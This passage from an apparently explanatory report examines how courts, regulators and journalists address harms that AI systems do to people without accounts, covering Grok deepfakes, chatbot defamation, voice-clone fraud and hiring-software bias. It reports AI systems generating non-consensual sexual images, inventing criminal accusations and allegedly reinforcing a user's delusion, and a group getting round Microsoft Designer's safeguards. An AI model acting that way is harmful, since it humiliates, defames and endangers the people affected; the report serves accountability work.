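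The developer needs the complainant's permission to investigate, which may mean keeping the material, searching its records for the person's name or photo, and sharing what it finds with another company. The AI Office asks for consent before it refers a complaint to another authority. A woman complaining about a sexual image of herself may reasonably refuse to send it to a company she has never dealt with. If the developer had kept digital fingerprints of the pictures its system produced, she could send a fingerprint instead, and the developer could use a match to find the request and the system version that produced the picture without anyone there looking at it. This would not work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

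Platforms could collect some of this information by adding two questions to their removal forms, asking whether she knows what tool made the picture and whether the platform may pass her report to the tool's developer. Both questions would have to be optional, because she should not have to identify an AI model before a site will take down a picture of her.

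## What courts can correct

A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer even if she has no account, and if she wins, the company has to pay for harm it could otherwise ignore (an externality, in economic terms). How well this works depends on how many victims can identify the company, afford to sue it and prove their case.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A company should take a precaution if

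B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the loss if that harm occurs.

Suppose a voice-cloning company could ask every speaker to record a consent statement, at a cost of $2 per clone, including lost sales. The check would prevent one fraud for every 2,000 clones, and each fraud costs the victim $6,000. The expected loss per clone (P × L) is $3, which is more than the check costs, so a company that skipped it would be negligent. If the check cost $4, skipping it would not be negligent, and the victims would bear the loss.

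A company that expected to pay for every preventable fraud would introduce the $2 check without being told to. But if only a fraction q of the victims identify the company, sue and win, its expected payment per clone is

q × P × L

If q is 1%, the company expects to pay three cents per clone and saves money by skipping the check. The check would save it money only if more than two-thirds of victims won. A court could in principle make up the difference by awarding each winner 100 times her loss. However, the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Even at that limit, the company would expect to pay only 30 cents per clone.

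The victim must also prove that the missing precaution caused her loss. The company can argue that the fraudster would have used a competitor if it had turned him away.

### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after an accident with rules that an authority sets beforehand. He identified four considerations that favour one or the other.

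Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand the risks and precautions better than a regulator does. Developers of image generators often do, because they see each request and can test what a filter would block. A voice-cloning company knows what a consent check costs but knows little about the victims' losses. When an employer uses software to score job applicants, neither the employer nor the vendor knows how many qualified people the software rejected. A regulator doesn't know either, but it could require them to find out.

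Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A business worth $1 million has no more to lose from a $100 million disaster than from a $1 million one. Google can pay large damages, but the people behind a small nudification service may have little money or be hard to find. The Independent's *Arizona women sue AI startup coach* describes a suit filed in January 2026 by three women against three men and four companies. The women allege that the men used their photos to create sexual chatbots and sold subscriptions to the chatbots. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona lawsuit filed against AI platforms over nonconsensual explicit deepfakes*, the women learned of the images only after the material went viral, and the station's reporters could not reach the defendants at the addresses in the lawsuit.

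Companies may also avoid lawsuits because nobody connects them to the harm, which is another reason to regulate. The grandmother deceived by a cloned voice can't name the product, and a woman may never see the sexual image someone made of her. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that experts see a similar lack of knowledge as a possible reason there have been few lawsuits over hiring software.

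Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone sues, while a regulator may have to inspect every company. But suing over a $6,000 fraud can easily cost more than $6,000. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many others in the same position, spreads the cost. The job applicants suing Workday argue that individual cases would be too expensive and complex to be realistic, according to Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*.

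Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation. For voice-clone fraud, there is strong reason to require consent checks in advance because the company whose tool made the clone is hard to trace. Liability is more promising for images from a large, identifiable developer's system. Victims of automated scoring probably need rules requiring that they be told about the scoring before they can make much use of the courts.

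### How product law came to protect bystanders

For a long time, US courts generally let only the buyer of a defective product sue its manufacturer. They gradually abandoned that restriction, first in negligence cases and later under strict liability, where the injured person must prove that a defect caused the injury but not that the manufacturer was careless.

In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders. A nearly new car had crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another car, apparently because its drive shaft had come loose. The court held that the people in the other car could rely on strict liability against the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect the car or choose a reputable maker and bystanders cannot. Someone whose voice a stranger clones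 with an AI system likewise has no chance to inspect the system or choose its maker.

Strict liability is harder to apply to a voice clone than to a drive shaft because the clone works as intended. A victim would have to argue that the design was defective because it lacked a reasonable safeguard, and the court would again have to compare costs and harm. Strict liability also mainly covers physical injury and property damage, but the grandmother lost money.

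The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. It protects people who did not buy the product, but only against certain kinds of damage, such as death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It would therefore not normally cover money lost in a scam.

### Responsibility for what a user did

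A developer whose customer used its product to harm someone can argue that the customer alone is responsible. WXXI News' *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a case that tests this argument. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, now called SpaceXAI, early in 2026. In July two more plaintiffs joined, and the group added Stability AI, developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that people they knew used the companies' models to turn photos of them as minors into sexual images. Their claims include negligence, defective design and producing child sexual abuse material.

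The last claim most directly answers the companies' likely defence, because it treats them as producers of the pictures. SpaceXAI runs Grok on its own servers and generates each image when a user asks for it, whereas a camera manufacturer has no part in a customer's photograph after selling the camera.

One plaintiff, Jane Doe 4, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photo of her, taken when she was about 11. She says SpaceXAI sent only one report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, left out the images and did not provide his IP address despite repeated official requests. If a court accepts this account, the company will find it harder to argue that it could not have known. Stability AI would have had no comparable record of people who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers, so a case against it over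 such use would have to concern how it trained and released the model.

A separate class action against xAI was filed much sooner after the harm. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, reports that a South Carolina woman posted a photo of herself clothed on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a bikini. She alleges that X refused to remove it and that it stayed up for three days. She sued on 23 January.

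Judges have so far made mainly procedural rulings in the Grok cases. In July, a judge let women suing xAI keep their names secret because they reasonably feared retaliation (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Without that protection, a woman might choose not to sue rather than attach her name to a sexual image. In September, a judge refused to pause a proposed class action over Grok images or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

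Having an account can make it harder to sue. The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexually explicit images that she alleges Grok made of her. The company then sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms of service barred her from suing in New York. In October 2026 a Texas judge refused to dismiss the company's case (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). A woman without an account has not agreed to such terms, but many of the women whose photos Grok altered had accounts on X, which belongs to the same company.

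The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, faces a harder question of cause. It sued OpenAI in December 2025, four months after her death, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. OpenAI can argue that he might have killed her anyway. The best evidence on this is his conversations with ChatGPT, and the estate says OpenAI refused to give it the full history. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting also raise a question of cause, but those plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the attacker's account and banned it.

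### Fault and damage in defamation

A person suing for defamation in the United States must generally prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to someone else, and was at fault. A private person usually has to show negligence, while a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A chatbot has no knowledge in this legal sense, so the plaintiff has to prove what people at the company knew or should have done.

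The radio host Mark Walters could not prove this. On 3 May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit, according to a filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023, and the judge refused to dismiss the case the following January (Brown and Hummel, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, 2024).

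In May 2025 the same judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and Riehl admitted that he had not believed the accusation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) adds that Walters, as a public figure, could not have proved actual malice. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm, says the judge also accepted that Walters had not shown negligence or recoverable damages.

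Riehl's doubts weakened Walters's case but also protected him from harm. An employer who believed a similar accusation would do more damage, but might reject the applicant without telling him why. The cases that are easiest to discover may therefore be poor examples of the harm chatbots do.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The company and four of its officers allege that Google falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and they want the statements removed, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025). Wolf River says customers believed the statements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that one customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000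 contract, even after the chief executive told him the claims were false.

Wolf River claims losses of $24.7 million for 2024 alone. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the case is much stronger than earlier ones because the company has evidence of specific losses and does not appear to be a public figure. But the court has not decided whether Google was at fault. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, and in January 2026 a judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it.

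Telling a company about a false statement can make fault easier to prove. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, complained to Google in May 2025 that AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google privately apologised, yet an Overview repeated the claim in June 2026. He alleges that another Overview called him a former drug kingpin in September. A judge had ruled that month that part of his defamation case could proceed. Keene must prove actual malice, and his complaints may help him do that. Google could answer that it tried to correct the first error and did not know about the new ones.

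Plaintiffs also struggle to prove how many people saw an answer. The conservative commentator Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely attributed criminal convictions and sexual assaults to him. He cites the AI's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users as evidence that others saw such claims. Google replied that he could not call the system unreliable and then rely on it. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case continue, because at that stage Starbuck's allegations only had to be conceivable, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). A chatbot's claim about its own audience is poor evidence. Google's records would be much better, but Starbuck can demand them only if the case continues long enough.

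Courts have also taken different views of warnings. The Delaware judge wanted to know which warnings readers had seen. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) discusses a temporary order by a Munich court that barred Google from repeating false claims linking two publishers to scams. Google had argued that readers could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers' chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. If a general warning were always enough, a developer could avoid liability without making its answers more accurate.

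### The dispute over Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a social media post usually has to sue whoever wrote it.

Section 230's protection can extend to claims over serious fraud. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a class action that accused Google of advertising its app store as safe while allowing fraudulent cryptocurrency apps on it. A federal judge found that Section 230 barred the claims, but the plaintiffs may amend them.

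The law professor Eugene Volokh argues on his blog that the immunity does not cover accusations that an AI system invents. It protects a company only from liability for information that others provide, and a company is itself a provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Wolf River says none of the pages that Google linked to contained the accusation. If so, only Google could have created it, and giving Google immunity would leave Wolf River with no author to sue.

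A developer could reply that a model writes nothing without a user's prompt and builds its answers from what other people have written. This argument is reasonable when a chatbot accurately repeats an accusation from a newspaper, but much weaker when it adds a crime that no source mentions.

The argument would apply differently to other kinds of output. A fraudster who uses a voice clone usually writes the words, so a voice-cloning company could say that he provided the information and it only supplied the sound. With a nudified photo, the user provides the original picture and the instruction, but the model creates the naked body. A hiring score comes from the vendor's own software. If courts follow Volokh's reasoning, immunity would be easiest to claim for voice clones, where the victim already has the most trouble identifying the company. None of the rulings described here settles the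 question.

### Vendors and the people they score

An applicant rejected by software may have to decide whether to sue the employer or the vendor. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the vendor Workday, claiming that employers using its software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that the software discriminates on all three grounds.

Workday had no contract with Mobley and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer in the case, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but let other claims continue. In June 2026 she let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses gaps in work history as a sign of disability or illness. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools consider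 only job qualifications.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November Workday, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", asked her to end that arrangement and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that Lin is due to hold a hearing on the wider classes in March 2027.

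Workday's strongest argument is that employers used its software differently. Each customer decides whether to switch on the three features in the case and how to configure them, so one applicant may have received a low score while another applied to an employer that used none of these features. But if Lin requires separate cases, each applicant would first have to find out which features every employer used. An employer could then argue that it relied on Workday's score, while Workday could argue that the employer made the decision.

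The tenants' settlement with SafeRent shows that a suit can lead a company to change its product without a judgment. In 2021 a landlord's screening process rejected Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who had a rent voucher. She and others sued in 2022, alleging that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

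In November 2024, a court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the scoring. That protects future applicants who will never know about the case. But because the parties settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory, so applicants suing other vendors have less to rely on than they would after a ruling against SafeRent.

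### How long it takes and what changes

Some victims sue quickly, but courts usually take much longer to issue substantive orders. The table includes Doe's suit against OpenAI over an alleged stalker, described earlier, because it led to the fastest order.

| Case | From harm to suit | From suit to order | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | About 1 month | 23 months | OpenAI won |
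| Wolf River v. Google | More than 2 months | 10 months | Case returned to state court |
| Keene v. Google | Under 4 months | About a year | Part of the case could proceed |
| Mobley v. Workday | Unclear | About 27 months | Others could join the age claim |
| Louis v. SafeRent | About a year | 30 months | Approved a settlement that changed the scoring |
| Doe v. OpenAI | At least 5 months | Under 1 month | Alleged stalker's account stayed locked |

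Lawsuits are slower for most victims than these cases suggest, because the list leaves out everyone who never learned whom to sue. Of the six orders, only the SafeRent settlement changed how a product treats other people. An order to keep one account locked is much easier to grant quickly, since the company doesn't have to redesign anything.

Delay matters more for AI than for many other products. By the time Walters lost, OpenAI had replaced the models that were available when Riehl asked his question. A ruling about an old model can still guide the design of a new one, but many people may suffer the same harm before the ruling comes.

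Lawsuits can uncover information that victims could not get by complaining. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses. In Walters' case, discovery helped OpenAI by establishing that Riehl had not believed ChatGPT. Workday has told the court in its case that most of its customers never used the feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job. Applicants could not have known this from a rejection email. But courts often keep commercially sensitive documents secret, so other victims may learn little from what the plaintiffs obtain.

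A lawsuit can also change a company's behaviour before any ruling. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company promised parental controls the same day and introduced them about a month later. The timing suggests that the suit influenced the company's decision, though OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and politicians.

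The evidence is weaker in cases about non-users. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 over an AI Overview that falsely called him a sex offender and allegedly caused him to lose a concert. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that the false summary no longer appears. But Google had said in December, before he sued, that it uses such errors to improve its systems. X announced its main restrictions on Grok before the South Carolina woman filed her case, so her suit cannot have caused them, although fear of lawsuits may have contributed.

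A defendant might hesitate to fix a product in case the change looks like an admission. In US federal courts, a rule generally stops plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect. SpaceXAI could therefore strengthen Grok's safeguards now without giving Jane Doe 4 evidence that the old ones were inadequate.

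## What regulators can correct

A regulator can investigate before any victim complains, and the changes it secures can protect people who never learn that they were at risk. A woman who sues over a fake sexual image of herself, by contrast, has to know that the image exists, find out whose tool made it and wait for a judge. How much regulation helps depends on which systems the law covers and how long the regulator takes to act.

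### Powers that victims lack

A regulator can demand a company's internal records. In its investigation of X, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, used formal powers to examine how the company had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily people could report it and how moderators had responded. Groups without such powers depend on a company's cooperation. AlgorithmWatch's *stop nudifying deepfakes* describes how the non-profit, which investigates automated systems, asked several companies for public data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Apple and Google gave it access, but X refused, although the DSA requires large platforms to share such data with researchers.

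Regulators may also be able to run tests that outsiders can't. Shultz and Mantzarlis tested nudification sites only with an AI-generated picture, so the sites' operators could reply that they would have blocked a photo of a real woman who had not consented. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) argues that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photos or legal protection for tests with real photos that people have donated.

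A court usually compensates the people who sued, whereas a regulator can order a change that applies to everyone and fine a company in proportion to its size. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A regulator can also set a rule before most of the harm occurs, as the FCC did when it ruled on AI voices in robocalls.

### Nine months of investigating X

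Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines within another week. All three restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards. A government can impose a block quickly because it doesn't first have to establish what went wrong inside the company. But a block also stops lawful use of the chatbot, and it doesn't prevent someone abroad from using Grok to digitally undress a woman in Jakarta.

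The attorneys general of California and Arizona both opened investigations, California's on 14 January. On 16 January California sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing and distributing non-consensual sexual images. X had announced its main restrictions two days earlier, so the letter cannot have prompted them. The letter also wasn't a finding that xAI had broken the law.

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. On 14 October, it reported that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its duties. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed to comply, it must publish its provisional reasons or send them to X, and consider X's reply before making a final decision.

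Ofcom's investigation had already found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict, and X had corrected this. The fault might have gone unnoticed without an investigation, because a child who got past the age check would have had little reason to complain. But a different problem had prompted the investigation.

Ofcom could not investigate how people made illegal images in the separate Grok app and website, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, but it approached xAI anyway. Ofcom says xAI responded in January by blocking images of real people in revealing clothing on the separate service. The company later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography there. CNA reports that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images even when users said the people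 shown had not consented, so a company's announcement of a restriction is weak evidence that it has fixed the problem.

A restriction based on the user's location also protects the user, but the victim of nudification is the person in the image. Blocking a tool in Britain can keep a British child from seeing pornography, but users in other countries can still use it to make nude images of a British woman.

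These changes suggest that a regulator can influence a company long before reaching a decision, and even where the regulator's legal powers are doubtful. X announced its block on revealing clothing two days after Ofcom opened the case, though it was also under pressure from the press and other governments. But informal pressure leaves no ruling for other developers to follow, and a company that later weakens a voluntary safeguard has not disobeyed an order.

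The Online Safety Act requires platforms to accept complaints from "affected persons", who include people in the UK who do not use the service but are the subject of something on it. Most feedback systems lack this feature. Ofcom is still examining X's duties on complaints and reporting, so its decision could clarify what duties a platform has to someone without an account.

### Risk reports that left out Grok

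The European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. That law requires very large platforms to assess every year how their services could cause serious harm to society, including gender-based violence. A platform therefore has to consider people who have never given it feedback.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual assessment reports X has produced mentioned the chatbot Grok as a potential risk. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a system closely related to it.

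Her article summarises a forthcoming study, and the Commission may disagree with her reading of the law. Grok launched only in November 2023, so the omission matters more in the later reports than in the first. Still, if a platform can exclude a new AI feature from its assessment, the duty to look for harm will be least useful when the feature is new and nobody has complained yet.

Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened. That pace is not unusual. On the same day, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, including AI-generated ones that impersonate public figures. It had opened that case in April 2024, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram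 users* reports that the Commission had fined only two companies under the DSA by then, X and Temu. Meta rejects the finding and says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

The Meta case could help people like Lea even if nobody identifies the AI model used to impersonate an actor. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and share warning signs with banks, which could stop a scam whichever AI tool the fraudsters used.

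### What the EU now bans

Euronews reports that until 2026, EU law dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, mainly through privacy and transparency rules. After the Grok scandal, legislators banned some of the tools used to make them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer a system in the EU if its purpose is to make such material.

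For a general tool such as Grok, the test has more parts. The company breaks the ban if

- people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material with the system
- they could do so without significant technical modification
- the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report

The regulation's examples of safeguards include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A company can comply without stopping every attempt if its measures match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing the banned material.

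The duty to correct reported misuse could matter a great deal to non-users. A developer that ignores a woman's report of misuse because she has no account may find it harder to argue that its safeguards were adequate. But her report has to reach the developer first, and the US Take It Down Act, for example, doesn't require platforms to forward removal requests to developers.

The ban does not cover all the kinds of images involved in the scandal that led to it. It does not apply to a realistic picture of a partly undressed person if it reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexual activity. Many of the images that Grok posted in January showed women in bikinis, so a system that produced only such images could remain legal under this rule. The women might still have claims under other laws on privacy or the use of their image.

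Legislators limited the ban partly to protect lawful uses. The regulation exempts virtual try-on tools that expose no intimate parts, medical images made with the patient's consent, and art that does not realistically show an identifiable person. A ban on all sexualised images would have protected more women, but developers would have had to decide which swimwear and fashion photos were too suggestive.

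Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that AlgorithmWatch had warned against making developers of open-weight models liable for every misuse by others, because this could discourage open research and strengthen the largest companies. She says the new rules take account of this by treating someone who removes a model's safeguards as the provider of a new system, who is responsible for it. This is fairer to the original developer, but the regulator then has to find a person who may be anonymous.

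### The sites that stayed online

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy, according to Mantzarlis. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports the same count from an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament. The visit figures also match, so the two reports probably share data and should not count as independent confirmation.

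The one site that appeared to have closed was subject to Estonian law. This suggests the ban has more effect on businesses within the EU's reach, but one site is very little evidence, and it may have closed for another reason. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has been a target of sexual deepfakes, compared a ban without enforcement to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

A count on the first day cannot show whether the ban will work, because regulators had not had time to investigate anyone. But some countries were not ready to enforce it. Krone's *KI-Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Austria and two other member states still had no AI authority more than a year after the deadline for creating one. Germany's network agency has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act. Where the AI Office is responsible, a national authority can ask it to act, and the office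 has up to four months to say whether it will.

The European Commission gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company the higher figure applies, so the percentage matters once turnover exceeds €500 million:

€35 million / 0.07 = €500 million

For small and medium-sized companies, however, the AI Act applies the lower figure. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million could therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to leave the market would threaten it more, if the authority could enforce it. The law professor Philipp Hacker, quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about safeguards.

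Regulators can also pressure the companies that nudification services depend on. According to Krone, all ten sites use Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, and at least five accept payment through companies such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. On 2 December the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks. Diario Libre's *Entra en vigor la prohibición de la UE contra los "deepfakes" sexualizados* (2026) notes that such a request can lead to an investigation but does not imply a breach. Cutting off payments would also hurt sites outside the EU, without anyone having to find their owners.

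### Which harms companies must report

Regulators could learn of problems sooner if companies had to report them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines these incidents similarly but allows only 72 hours to report them.

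Neither law was written for harms like those the grandmother and Holmen suffered. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the things the law lists, such as helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An incident that injures one person can fall under the law, but only if the developer lost control of the model or someone gained unauthorised access to its weights.

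People who reported AI-related fraud to the FBI in 2025 lost about $893 million. Even if a single model had caused all of those losses in one incident, the total would have been below California's threshold.

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold. A "serious incident" can be one death, serious harm to a person's health or property, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. But the duty to report applies mainly to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office.

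The table applies these definitions to harms described earlier, as if each had occurred where the law applies.

| Harm | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A grandmother loses money to a cloned voice | No | Probably not, since voice generators are not usually high-risk |
| Grok undresses a woman in a photo | No | Possibly, if one of the largest models made the image |
| ChatGPT falsely calls Holmen a murderer | No | Possibly, as a breach of data protection law |
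| Hiring software discriminates against an applicant | No | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Police arrest the wrong person after a face match | No | Probably, once the high-risk rules apply |
| A ChatGPT user kills eight people | No | Possibly, if the model contributed to the deaths |

The EU's definition therefore best covers people subject to automated decisions, whom the study of 499 generative AI incidents hardly included. The definition does little for victims of voice cloning. The entries marked "possibly" depend on how regulators interpret an incident that a model caused only indirectly, through what a user did with it.

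California's high threshold makes sense because the law is meant to warn the state of disasters, and an office that received a report about every false statement by a chatbot could miss the one about a weapon. But a state could ask for totals instead of individual reports. The developer of an image generator could report each quarter how many requests to undress real people it had detected, how many had succeeded and how many complaints it had received from people without accounts. A regulator would then notice a sudden rise without reading thousands of cases.

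A company can report only what it knows. Under the AI Act, an employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the software's provider, but an employer that never finds out whether it rejected qualified people has nothing to report. SB 53 lets members of the public, as well as companies, report critical safety incidents, but the same definition of an incident applies to both.

### Speed and proof

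Grok's account posted millions of the images in less than two weeks, so even a regulator that finished in one month, rather than Ofcom's nine, would have acted after most of the public images appeared. This is a strong argument for temporary orders that stop a harmful feature during an investigation.

Suppose that p is the probability that the feature breaks the law, H is the harm it would do each day if so, and C is the daily cost to people who use it lawfully. Suspending the feature is worthwhile on average if

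p × H > C

If the harm from a tool would be ten times the loss from blocking it, a regulator needs to be only a little more than 10% sure of the harm to justify a block. The loss is probably small for a tool that lets strangers undress people in photos. It is much larger for a whole chatbot, so a temporary order should cover as little as possible. The calculation is only a guide, since nobody can measure humiliation and lost convenience on the same scale.

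The DSA allows the Commission to order temporary measures before it reaches a final decision, but only when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to "recipients of the service", which means people who use it. Many of the women whose photos Grok altered had accounts on X. If most of the victims had not used X, the company could have argued that the power did not apply, however serious the harm.

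A fine requires much stronger proof, because it punishes the company and a court may later examine every step. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022 because of flaws in the Commission's analysis, and the EU's highest court upheld that judgment in 2024. If Ofcom or the Commission made a similar mistake with X, it could spend years defending the decision, and other companies might conclude they had little to fear.

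The company's right to reply also has practical value. X may know why a filter failed, or be able to show that someone else's tool made some of the images. A regulator that hears this before deciding is less likely to order a change that doesn't work. Hearing the company takes time, but a temporary order can protect people in the meantime, provided it has an end date and the company can challenge it quickly.

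## What journalists and researchers find

Journalists can't fine a company or demand its records, but they can publish within days, even if no law covers the system. Researchers usually take longer but can measure how common a problem is, and like journalists, they depend on being able to see the harm.

### From a tip to a published finding

Suppose a student tells a reporter that boys at her school are sharing a nude picture of her. The reporter can show that the picture is fake by finding the original photo. Linking it to a particular app is harder, and may depend on a watermark or on messages about how the boys made it. The reporter can use a photo of a consenting adult to test whether the app makes fake nudes, but the test wouldn't prove that the app made this picture.

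One case could be rare, so a journalist looks for something to count, such as advertisements for the app involved or members of a group where people trade the pictures it makes. Researchers often start by counting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, sampled Grok's images without waiting for a victim to come forward.

Before publishing, a reporter asks the company for comment. The company may correct a mistake in her findings, and its press office has a reason to answer before the story appears. Apple removed 19 disguised nudification apps after WIRED contacted it, and the people in the pictures did not have to file anything.

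### The Taylor Swift images

Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift went viral on X on 24 January 2024. NBC New York reported that they drew more than 27 million views in 19 hours before X suspended the account that posted them. The station said their origin was unclear, although a watermark pointed to a website known for fake nudes of celebrities.

404 Media, a technology news site, traced the AI-generated pornographic images of Taylor Swift to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel. Its article *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that people in the channel were using Designer, Microsoft's image generator, to make pictures of celebrities. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes 404 Media's earlier description of the group as dedicated to abusive images of women. Microsoft said on Friday 26 January that it was investigating,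 and on Monday 29 January, five days after the images went viral, it announced that it had added protections to Designer.

Microsoft's Friday statement did not confirm that Designer had made the images of Swift. The reporting is good evidence that the group used Designer, but weaker evidence that Designer made any particular picture. Microsoft did not need to know which pictures Designer had made before acting, because the reporters had found a weakness that its staff could reproduce and fix. Few victims can identify such a weakness when they complain.

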